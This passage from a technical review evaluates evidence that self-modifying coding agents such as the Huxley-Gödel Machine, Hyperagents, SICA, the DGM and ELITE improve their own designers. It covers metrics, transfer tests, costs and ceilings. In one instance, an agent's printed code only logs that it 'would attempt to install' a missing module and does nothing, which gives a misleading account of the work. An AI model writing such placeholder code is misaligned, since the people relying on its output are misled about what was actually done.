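This brings back the later consequences that a benchmark run leaves out. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs are free and every rewrite costs one unit of the budget. The proof is short because the true value already accounts for all later rewrites. The hard part is finding that value, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate it, by pooling all the test results in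 a clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests taken in the clade}}$$

Suppose a search has produced two agents, A and B, with three descendants each, and has tested every agent on 20 tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 10 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 9 | 45% |
| A2 | A | 5 | 25% |
| A3 | A1 | 8 | 40% |
| B | | 7 | 35% |
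| B1 | B | 11 | 55% |
| B2 | B | 10 | 50% |
| B3 | B1 | 12 | 60% |

Agent A's own score is 15 points higher than agent B's. But A's clade solved 32 of 80 tasks (40%), while B's solved 40 of 80 (50%), so the clade estimate is higher for B. A search that compared only the two agents' own scores would build on A, whose descendants are all worse than A itself.

### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine searches

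SICA and the DGM test each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as they build it. At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either builds another agent or runs one more test on an existing one. It keeps the number of agents near $N^{0.6}$ after $N$ tests, or about 55 agents after 800 tests. Promising agents get many more tests than unpromising ones.

The system picks a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random but plausible success rate for each clade, given the clade's results so far, and edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. Draws for a clade with few tests vary widely, so the system still sometimes picks that clade's agent. As the budget runs out, the draws vary less and the search concentrates on the clades that have done best.

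### How well scores predict later progress

Wang and colleagues ran all three systems with the same simple starting agent, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot. They measured each agent's later progress as the highest score among its descendants, not counting the agent's own score. In the example, later progress is 45% for A and 60% for B.

For SICA and the DGM, the prediction was the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the clade estimate. To keep the answer out of that prediction, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own results and the whole branch that contains its best descendant. This leaves only B2 for B and only A2 for A, so the predictions are 50% and 25%.

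The table gives the correlations between prediction and later progress. The weighted figures count a prediction more heavily if it rests on more tests.

| Benchmark and weighting | SICA | DGM | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

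Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for. With the weighted correlations, an agent's own score accounts for 8% to 20% of the variation in later progress, while the clade estimate accounts for 39% to 61%. Without the weights, the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller.

These correlations are not precise to three decimal places. SICA tests each agent on the whole set, and its SWE-bench run broke down after 360 tests, enough for only six agents. Its Polyglot run had room for about 13. If the correlations come from these runs, they are based on very few agents, and even fewer after excluding those without descendants. With 12 independent agents, a correlation of 0.274 has a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.73, which includes both zero and the clade estimate's 0.626.

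### Does the definition of progress favour the clade estimate?

To some extent it does. But an agent's later progress, meaning the highest score among its descendants, depends on where the family started as well as on how much it improved. An agent that scores 50% and only produces copies of itself gets a later progress of 50%. An agent that scores 20% and whose best descendant scores 40% gets only 40%, even though its family improved and the first one didn't. Two branches from the same parent also inherit the same tools, so one branch's score can predict the other's regardless of how well either branch edits code.

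The definition also lowers the correlation with an agent's own score for two reasons unrelated to design skill. The first agent in a search is usually one of the weakest, but it ties for the highest possible value because the eventual winner is always among its descendants. The winner's value excludes its own score, and the winner may have no descendants. Every ancestor of the winner also gets full credit, even if one late designer made all the useful changes.

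Another weakness of the comparison is that the correlations seem to come from different family trees. SICA and the DGM both use an agent's own score as the prediction, so their correlations could differ only if Wang and colleagues calculated them on different trees. The clade estimate presumably comes from a third. Calculating the correlations for an agent's own score and the clade estimate on the same tree would show how much of the gap is due to the measure. The adjusted estimate is also undefined for an agent with only one child, because removing the best branch leaves nothing.

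These experiments therefore show that a high score doesn't reliably predict which branch will do best, but they don't measure how well an agent designs. They give little support to the assumption that the best coder is the best designer, and don't refute it either.

In *Beneath the Surface*, a different group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with a more controlled method. They took four pools of existing agents and tried to improve the agents in each pool by the same process. In none of the pools did the top scorer gain the most on average. If the top scorer had a 50% chance of being the best starting point in each pool, this result would occur only one time in 16. But because the process was the same for every agent, the experiment measures how easily an agent can be improved, not how well it improves other agents. Differences in how easily agents can be improved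 may also explain some of the mismatch in the Huxley-Gödel experiments.

### What the new search rule gained

With a budget of 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found the best agents, but its lead was small.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench. The Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, so its lead there would also be two tasks. It also differs from the other systems in when it tests agents and which ones it tests, so the clade estimate may not be the cause of even this small lead.

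A longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain of 11 tasks. The method finds better coding agents, but Wang and colleagues did not compare how well an early agent and a late one could improve the same agent.

They do describe one agent that changed how it edits itself, by making several rounds of modifications in response to a single request. But part of the code they print is only a placeholder. When a Python module is missing, the agent logs that it "would attempt to install" the module and does nothing else.

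*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps the archive of self-modified agents but tries to improve the evidence used to choose each edit. Choosing the right parent agent doesn't help much if the designer then learns little about what to change.

### A designer that can rewrite itself

Hyperagents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine and shares two authors with it, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune. A hyperagent is one program that contains both a task agent and a designer, and the designer can edit the task agent or itself. Gödel Agent had the same arrangement in 2024, but Hyperagents adds an archive and much better controls.

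The main change from the DGM is that no fixed step determines what the designer should improve. The first designer receives the location of its code and of earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It has one tool for shell commands and one for editing files. The first task agent calls a language model once and returns the reply. People still set the models, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

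Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on the two tasks the original DGM had failed at, judging papers and designing robot rewards. These tasks separate coding skill from task performance, because an agent can get better at judging papers without getting better at editing code. Across five runs, the median test scores reached 0.710 for judging papers and 0.372 for designing rewards. Both are higher than the scores of the DGM that people had customised for these tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore did about as well without that customisation.

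The editable designer gave no clear advantage on Polyglot. With it, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the DGM. This is the result to expect if the fixed step does little harm in coding, the domain people wrote it for.

The designers changed in ways that no coding benchmark directly rewards. One began to read earlier test results before making changes. Another kept a record of scores by round and a memory file explaining why particular changes had failed. In one case, the system found that its paper reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, the reviewer's accuracy rose to 63%. These are skills for choosing what to change, and none of the fourteen changes listed for SICA's main run involves a similar skill.

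### Measuring a designer with improvement@k

To score the designer separately from the task agent, Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k. They freeze a designer $M$, give it a starting task agent $A$ and let it create up to $k$ new agents from $A$ and its descendants. The measure is the gain of the best new agent over the starting one:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M, A) = U(A_{\text{best}}) - U(A)$$

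$A_{\text{best}}$ is the agent that scores highest on validation tasks. The gain is calculated on separate test tasks, so a lucky validation score doesn't inflate it. If the starting agent scores 30% on the test tasks and the chosen agent scores 55%, improvement@k is 25 percentage points. Comparing improvement@k for two designers that start from the same agent is a swap test.

The measure treats all points as equally hard to gain, so it is useful only for comparing designers with similar starting agents. It also counts rounds, and a rewritten designer may make more model calls per round than the first one, up to a time limit, so equal values of $k$ don't guarantee equal amounts of computation.

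### Designers on a new task

The test task was grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. An agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, then chooses one of four grades. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

Zhang and colleagues took one agent from each earlier run on papers and robots, chosen by how much its descendants improved on it. They multiplied each descendant's gain over the agent by 0.6 for every generation between them, then averaged the results. In the family of eight agents above, B would get +10 points and A −7.2. Unlike Wang and colleagues' measure of later progress, this one counts gains instead of high scores and gives distant descendants less weight.

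They then froze each designer and ran it for 50 rounds on the grading task, with five runs per condition.

| Designer | Who decides what to change | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First designer | Fixed request-writing step | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| From customised DGM runs | Fixed request-writing step | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |
| First designer | The designer | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
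| From hyperagent runs | The designer | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The designers from the customised DGM runs were no better than the first designer. The designers from the hyperagent runs produced graders that agreed with the experts 63% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM had not learned to improve agents in general.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the DGM's designers, because they had to follow requests from the fixed step. If those requests never identified the main fault, even an excellent designer would have scored zero. A fairer test would let the DGM's designers choose their own changes, as the hyperagents did.

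### Was it the designer or the task agent?

A transferred hyperagent includes both its task agent and its designer, so either could have produced the gain. The revised paper separates their effects by transferring one part at a time and resetting the other to its first version.

| Transferred part | Improvement@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
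| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Designer only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The designer accounts for nearly all of the gain. The runs with only the designer and those with neither part start from the same task agent, so they form a swap test with the budget matched in rounds. All five later designers did better than the first designer did in any of its five runs. If the designers were equally good, all five would come out ahead by chance only once in 252 times. None of the five systems from 2023 to 2025 has evidence this direct that a designer got better in general, since STOP's improvers were tested only on writing ordinary algorithms.

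### A score of zero and the wrong output format

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The first task agent scored 0.0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because its language model couldn't grade mathematics. A program that picked one of the four grades at random and formatted it correctly would be right about 25% of the time, so fixing the format could produce a large part of the 62-point gain. A sensible prompt could produce much of the rest.

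The transferred designers had an advantage here because their families had already overcome the same kind of format error, which the first task agent made when judging papers. One habit might have been enough, such as looking at the test results before editing the code. That is a real improvement in designing, and it carried over to a new task, but a person could have added it to the first designer's instructions in one sentence.

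A longer experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on the grading task for 200 rounds, this time letting the designers keep changing. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch. The difference isn't statistically significant. The transferred designers got past the first obstacle much sooner, but there is no good evidence that they led to higher final scores.

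Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people. After 200 rounds with a transferred designer, agreement with the experts on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a useful gain on a strong starting point. But Zhang and colleagues report no matching run with the first designer, so it is unclear whether the transferred designer was needed. Giving both designers ProofAutoGrader and 50 rounds would test this.

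The system also scored lower when the hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents than when they used the rule people had written. The average test score on papers and robots was 0.491 when they could rewrite the rule, 0.532 with the human-written rule, and 0.428 with random choice. None of these differences is statistically significant, but there is no sign yet that the system can choose parents better than people can.

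Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. Chen and colleagues say that establishing it would take repeated swap tests in which the designers' advantage keeps growing over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost reported. The Hyperagents experiments compare the first designer with one late designer from each run, so they show only a single step up in skill, which could have come from one good edit.

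### What changes for the 2025 systems

None of the verdicts on SICA or the DGM changes, but some now have firmer support and others have less.

SICA's "partly met" verdict on sustained returns now rests entirely on the rise in its coding scores. Only the assumption that better coding means better self-editing linked that rise to a better designer, and the Huxley-Gödel experiments give little reason to rely on it, though they don't show that SICA's designer failed to improve. The verdicts on meta-level change and persistence stay the same because they concern what the system rewrites and keeps.

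The DGM's fixed-designer control still provides some evidence that earlier edits helped with later ones in coding. The transfer test doesn't contradict this, because its DGM designers came from runs that selected for better paper reviews and robot rewards, not better coding. Nobody has run the same test with a designer from the original SWE-bench run on a coding agent that already works. The verdict on sustained returns therefore stays at "partly met".

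Hyperagents strengthens the case for rating the DGM "partly met" on meta-level change, because it shows that designers can learn useful habits once they control the step that decides what to improve. The generality rating also stays at "partly met", because it is based on how well the finished coding agents did on other models and benchmarks. But the failure on mathematics grading is evidence against any claim that the DGM learned a general skill of self-improvement.

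## How long the gains last and what they cost

If rewriting makes a designer better, later rounds should keep producing gains. The five original experiments were too short to test this well, since the longest had only 80 rounds. SICA and the DGM both reached their best scores late in the run, so those runs don't show whether progress was about to stop.

### Rounds, best scores and costs

| System | Rounds in the main runs | When the best score last rose | Cost |
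|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | 3 | Round 3, on average | About 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round |
| Meta Agent Search | 25 or 30 | Round 12 or later, on ARC | \$300 to \$500 |
| Gödel Agent | Up to 30 | After many rounds on MGSM; flat in the Game of 24 once solved | About \$15 |
| SICA | 15 | Round 14, on SWE-bench | About \$7,000 |
| DGM | 80 | After round 56, on SWE-bench | About \$22,000 and two weeks |

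A round of Gödel Agent cost about 50 cents, compared with roughly \$275 for the DGM and \$467 for SICA. Most of the difference comes from testing. Answering a mathematics question takes a few calls to a cheap model, while an agent working on a SWE-bench issue may make dozens of calls.

A best score that comes late in a run is weak evidence that more rounds keep producing gains. If the DGM's 81 agents were all equally good and only luck separated their scores, there would still be a 30% chance (24 in 81) of the top score appearing after round 56. The DGM's total gain was far too large to be luck, but luck may explain the last few points.

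### What SICA's curve can show

SICA's best SWE-bench score rose from 17% at the start to 22% in round 3, 38% in round 4, 47% in round 9 and 53% in round 14. It gained 21 points in the first four rounds, 9 in the next five and 6 in the five after that. Points get harder to gain as an agent approaches the most it can score, so the smaller gains may not mean that improvement is slowing. The share of the remaining gap that each round closes is a fairer measure, but it depends on what that maximum score is.

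| Assumed ceiling | Rounds 0 to 4 | Rounds 4 to 9 | Rounds 9 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% per round | 3% | 2% |
| 60% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| 55% | 18% | 14% | 24% |

With a ceiling of 100%, returns diminish throughout. With a ceiling of 60%, the rate changes little, as it would if the designer never improved. With a ceiling of 55%, the last rounds are the most productive, which looks like compounding. We can't determine the ceiling from the scores, but 55% to 60% is plausible because good hand-built agents scored 49% to 53% with essentially the same model. The scores are also noisy. If the round 14 agent had solved two fewer problems, the 24% in the table would drop to about 6%.

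A fixed designer that closes 12% of the gap to 60% in every round would produce

$$s_n = 60 - 43 \times 0.88^{\,n}$$

which gives 17, 31, 34, 46 and 53 at the same five points. Only the value for round 3 misses by more than a standard error. So SICA's curve is about what one would expect if an unchanging designer had repaired an inefficient starting agent.

A curve that bent upwards wouldn't prove compounding either, because scores can rise faster and faster while the designer works at a constant speed. The simulation in *Mendel Gödel Machine* treats a scaffold as 100 components and assumes that each task needs five of them to work. With $d$ faulty components, the chance of solving a task is about $(1 - d/100)^5$. If a designer starts with 40 faults and repairs ten at a time, the score rises from 8% to 17%, 33%, 59% and 100%, with each batch of repairs adding more than the one before.

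The curve alone therefore can't show whether the gains came from repair or compounding, but most of the other evidence favours repair. SICA began with a slow file editor and a strict time limit, and every change listed for its run involved editing files or finding code. When the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers ran the same kind of loop from a higher starting score, it gained 10 points, compared with SICA's 36.

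*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that rounds must add less and less if an agent can only ever choose from the same changes, and that returns can hold up only if new changes come within its reach. A faster file editor lets SICA make the same changes sooner. Evidence of compounding would have to show that a later designer makes useful changes that the first could not have made at all, or not at a reasonable cost.

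### Tools that last for one task

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of self-modification that makes it easier to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Live-SWE-agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. Live-SWE-agent adds a prompt encouraging the model to write scripts and use them as tools. After every step, it also sends the model a short message asking whether a new tool would help.

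One of these tools replaces text in a file and prints a warning if the text isn't there. The standard shell command for this, `sed`, reports success even when it changes nothing, which can mislead an agent. The model wrote another tool for a single issue, to display files in MARC, a format for library catalogues.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 |
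| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |

These are scores on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Each gain on its own could be chance, but the average gain over four models, 3.7 points, is about 2.5 standard errors, so tool-building probably helps. Changing the model makes a much larger difference. With the 100-line scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.4 points more than GPT-5 mini.

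In a smaller experiment on 50 of the problems, tool-building raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76%, nearly three times its gain on the full benchmark. SICA's main run also used 50 problems. The weakest model that Xia and colleagues tried, GPT-5 nano, fell from 44% to 14% because it often got stuck in a loop instead of making useful tools.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when a task ends and starts the next one from the same 100 lines of code, so it fails the persistence criterion, although Xia and colleagues suggest that a later version could save useful tools. On the 60 problems used to compare the other three systems, it scored 65.0%, against 50.0% for SICA, 53.3% for the DGM and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its five-problem lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine could be luck, but it needed no search, while the DGM's search took 1,231 hours and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's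 took 512. By late 2025, a model could write a decent file editor whenever it needed one, so an improvement that SICA and the DGM had to discover and preserve had become easy to recreate.

### The 2025 scores in retrospect

In May 2025 the DGM solved 50% of SWE-bench Verified, matching a strong hand-built agent. Six months later, a minimal scaffold with Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 70.6%, and Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4%, more than any agent on the public leaderboard. OpenAI has since stopped evaluating its models on the benchmark. In 2026 even Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open-weight model, solved 68.3% of a 60-problem subset before any rewriting, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine*.

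Researchers now often use SWE-bench Verified as a secondary check. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared self-improving agents on the harder SWE-bench Pro and used 50 Verified problems only to see whether the gains carried over. With Claude Opus 5.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 35 of those 50 problems before it rewrote anything.

Stronger models also make further gains harder to find, because a rewrite can break things as well as fix them. If an agent solves a share $p$ of its tasks, and a rewrite recovers a share $r$ of the failures but breaks a share $b$ of the successes, the score changes by

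$$r(1-p) - bp$$

Progress can flatten even if the designer gets no worse at writing changes. If a rewrite fixes 20% of failures and breaks 5% of successes, an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks gains 7.5 points, but one that succeeds on 90% loses 2.5. *TransHarness* (2026) therefore argues that rewrites for strong agents must find overlooked problems while preserving what already works.

A scaffold tuned for one model may also help less with later ones. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that a scaffold's code contains assumptions about how the model will act, which become outdated as models change. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent is a counterexample, since it gained more with a newer model than with the one it was developed on.

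### Spending less on tests

The successors from 2026 try to learn more from each test, or to run fewer of them.

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search rule but changes what the designer reads before an edit. The designer usually reads the log of one failed task. In the new system it may also read a second log from the same agent, because a mistake that recurs across tasks is more likely to come from the scaffold. Or it may read how an agent from another branch handled the same task, and adapt the method that worked. Each run built 24 agents and made 200 task attempts. On eight H100 graphics processors, this took 40 hours for Polyglot and 96 for SWE-bench Verified. The score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same budget. On 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, only three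 problems ahead of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, use a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the source code of two agents and picks the one it expects to do better. Their system, SIFT, compares each new agent with up to ten strong earlier ones and turns the results into a strength $\theta$ for every agent, much like a chess rating:

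$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about \$6. SIFT can also build on a promising agent before its tests have finished. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a 30-round run cost \$34 and took 6.7 hours. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 20.0% to 31.1%, close to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5%.

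With o3-mini, the model the DGM used to solve Polyglot tasks, SIFT improved from 14.2% to 35.1%, and three repeat runs finished between 32.0% and 35.6%. The DGM reached 30.7% after 80 rounds. The 35.1% run used GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than o3-mini, as the judge. Without a judge, SIFT scored 29.8%, so its advantage over the DGM may come from the judge's knowledge of good code.

Ren and colleagues go furthest, with a method called ELITE that runs no benchmark tasks during the search. In each round:

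1. The model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven separate improvements.
2. The agent implements each one in its own copy of the current version.
3. Automatic checks reject copies that don't compile, load or stay within the permitted files.
4. The agent compares the surviving copies and writes one new version that combines compatible changes.
5. The new version replaces the old one if it passes further checks that it can run.

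These checks show that the program works, but not that it solves more problems. Averaged over three runs, ten rounds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. A run took 4.9 hours and cost about \$8. The DGM reached 86.7% with the same model and starting agent, but took 43 hours and cost \$45.

The DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used those 60 tasks to guide their searches, while ELITE never saw its results on them. ELITE gained 9.3 points on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems and 5.3 points on 50 Polyglot exercises. The DGM lost about a point on each, so nearly all of its 27-point gain was specific to the search benchmark. A variant of ELITE tested seven candidates on 30 Pro tasks and kept the best one. Its Pro score rose to 91.7%, but it scored lower than ordinary ELITE on the other two benchmarks. This variant ran only once.

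### Whether the returns continue

Ren and colleagues traced one DeepSeek run of ELITE in detail and tested each accepted version afterwards. The first accepted version produced most of the gain, raising the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more, two of which lowered the score, brought it to 86.7%, a further gain of three tasks.

The seven trial copies behind that first version had different aims, but six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own. If each had fixed a separate weakness worth about 20 points, combining several should have gained more than the 21.7 points it did. Many of the copies probably removed the same obstacle. Like the DGM's first agent, the starting agent could only overwrite whole files, so here too much of the improvement came from repairing a crude starting point.

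By contrast, a run that started from mini-SWE-agent, a more established agent, improved gradually, as we would expect if later rounds still matter. With Claude Opus 5.5, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 73.3% in the first accepted version, 80.0% in the third and 83.3% in the sixth. But that gain is only seven tasks in a single run. With the Verified and Polyglot tests included, the agent went from solving 114 of 160 tasks to 128, a rise of about 1.8 standard errors.

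We can't tell from the Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot run whether progress had stopped. Its developers selected the sixteenth of 24 agents, which had solved 91% of 35 attempts. Two later agents had perfect scores, but on only 15 and 4 of the search's 200 attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 91% would solve 15 out of 15 about a quarter of the time, so these are too few attempts to tell whether the later agents were better.

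The average Polyglot score across SIFT's archive rose steadily over 30 rounds. But a separate experiment on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, shows that gains made during the search may not hold on the full benchmark. The best score during the search rose from 14 to 19 of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the agent with that score averaged 25 of 89 tasks over three repeats, one fewer than the starting agent.

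Its main new feature, a program that checks answers, was off by default. The judge found this in the code and picked another agent, which had solved 18 of the 50 but averaged 32.7 of 89 in the full tests. A plot of the best search score would have shown a ten-point improvement that did not exist.

### Rewriting compared with trying again

Sustained returns also have to beat the simplest other use of the money, letting an unchanged agent try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 89 command-line tasks with three recent models, allowing every method five attempts per task. ("Harness" means scaffold.)

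When the agents had no access to the tests, the original scaffold averaged 68.2% with one attempt. The score rose to 72.3% with five attempts and the model choosing the best answer, but fell to 67.4% after five rounds of rewriting. When the agents could use the tests, the rewritten scaffold solved 69.7% in a single attempt and the original solved 67.6%, a difference well within the noise. Repeated attempts reached 82.0%, because running the tests could identify any correct answer among them.

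This comparison somewhat understates the value of rewriting. A better scaffold helps with every future task without further search, whereas repeated attempts multiply the computation each task needs, and outside a benchmark there may be no tests to pick out the right answer. Five rounds is also a short run. Wang and colleagues found more promising results in long games, where rewriting the scaffold for each game beat repeated refinement by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. Because those scaffolds were suited to particular games, the results show useful adaptation within a task but not a designer that keeps improving.

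### The missing experiment

The best evidence for lasting returns comes from the DGM's long SWE-bench run and ELITE's gradual progress starting from mini-SWE-agent. Both are single runs, and neither compares early and late designers on the same agent. The Hyperagents experiments lasted longer, up to 200 rounds, but transferred designers had no clear lead at the end.

A convincing test would start from a good modern scaffold and consist of several runs of a few hundred rounds each. It would include a frozen designer with the same total budget and swap tests at several points in each run. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing updated and frozen agents under matched conditions on held-out tasks, and reporting what got worse as well as what improved.

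Cost is no longer a strong reason to leave this out. In 2025 the DGM's developers paid nearly \$6 for each SWE-bench attempt. In Ren and colleagues' rerun with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the whole search, including the edits, cost less than 6 cents per attempt. At that price, researchers could take designers from four points in a run, have each build ten agents from the same start, and give each agent 1,000 attempts. This would cost about \$2,200, a tenth of what the original SWE-bench run cost.

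## Can a system with a fixed language model qualify?

All five systems keep their language model fixed. One objection, which would affect every verdict on them, is that such a system only learns to make better use of a fixed ability, so its gains must run out. The opposing view is that the scaffold is as much a part of the system as the model, and that a system qualifies if it rewrites the part that produces later rewrites. Zelikman and colleagues agreed with the objection, writing that the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) was not full recursive self-improvement.

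### Is the model the real designer?

The objection is strongest when it is about the part of the system that designs the changes. In a self-editing system, the code determines what the model reads and what happens to its replies, but the model generates the changes, and its built-in knowledge is the same in round 80 as in round 1. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful.

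Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) make an empirical version of this argument in *SIA*. They observe that scaffold edits mostly improve ordinary software engineering, such as parsing and retries, and rarely produce reasoning that the model couldn't have produced with the right prompt. The file editors that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) built are good examples of such improvements.

A designer's code, and not only its model, affects how well it designs. In the Hyperagents transfer experiments, later designers far outperformed the first one from the same start. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* tests this again with one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which plays text-based games, rewrites the scaffold it plays with, and rewrites the strategy code that guides those rewrites. A control keeps the strategy code fixed. The table shows average progress through each game after five rounds.

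| Game | Starting scaffold | Fixed strategy code | Rewritable strategy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Crafter | 11.6% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| TextWorld | 40.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% |
| MiniHack | 0.8% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| NetHack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The rewritable version did better on the first four games, by up to 19 points. This is weaker evidence than a swap test because the two searches soon diverged, and the reported uncertainties cover repeated games, not repeated searches. On held-out puzzles from another game, the two versions did about equally well (98% against 100%, 100% against 96%, and 36% against 34%).

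The paper attributes the failure on NetHack partly to the limits of the model. But a score that is nearly always zero also gives a designer almost nothing to learn from, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What a ceiling rules out

A system with a fixed model presumably has some limit. *Audit the Scaffold* works out what follows from this. If a quality score starts at $V_0$ and can never exceed $B$, and round $t$ adds $\eta_t$, then

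$$\sum_t \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

The same is true of any score with a maximum, whatever changes inside the system. A system that retrained its model every round still couldn't score above 100% on a benchmark.

The inequality also doesn't require the gains to shrink from the start. Suppose the ceiling is 60%, the agent starts at 20%, and the designer closes 10% of the remaining gap in the first round, 20% in the second and 40% in the third. The gains are 4, 7.2 and 11.5 points. They grow because the designer is improving, even though the total can never exceed 40 points. A system with a ceiling can therefore still be recursive, though it can't meet Yampolskiy's strict definition, which requires unlimited growth.

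The height of the ceiling is also unclear. *Audit the Scaffold* explicitly assumes that the weights set a limit no scaffold can raise. That assumption looks doubtful if the scaffold can learn from data. In one of Hebbar and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Scaffold edits alone raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, mainly by adding a conventional text classifier. Such a classifier learns from labelled examples, so the agent gained knowledge while its language model stayed the same.

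Levelling off isn't a reliable sign of a fixed model either. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one commit to the next. It fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed.

### A tool the model could have written in round one

It is harder to say whether a better tool counts if the same model could have written it at the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably have written SICA's file editor in the first round if someone had asked for one.

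A tool counts as a meta-level change if later rounds use it to make further changes. It also makes the designer better if those changes succeed more often. Suppose a designer has a 10% chance per round of completing an intricate edit, and the same model with a better file editor has a 30% chance. The expected wait falls from ten rounds to about three. The model could have written the editor at any time, but having it still speeds up later work. The DGM's fixed-designer control gives some evidence of this effect.

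The objection is more damaging to claims of sustained returns. If the first designer can make most of the useful changes immediately, later rounds are still recursive but add little. The DeepSeek run of ELITE seems to be such a case, since it made most of its gain in the first round.

Some tools may extend what an agent can do as well as save time. *Audit the Scaffold* gives the example of an agent that writes and keeps a script for running tests in isolation, which lets it check patches it couldn't check before. The paper also proposes an experiment to look for such effects. Researchers would give one frozen model four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, they would count the tasks that the model solves in at least one of many attempts. If the model solved tasks with a richer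 scaffold that it never solved with the simpler ones, the richer scaffold would have extended what the agent can do. The experiment hasn't been run, so nobody knows how much a scaffold can add in this way.

Keeping the language model fixed therefore doesn't change the verdicts on meta-level change or persistence. It is a reason to expect diminishing returns, but only experiments can show when they would begin.

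### Four conditions for recursive self-design

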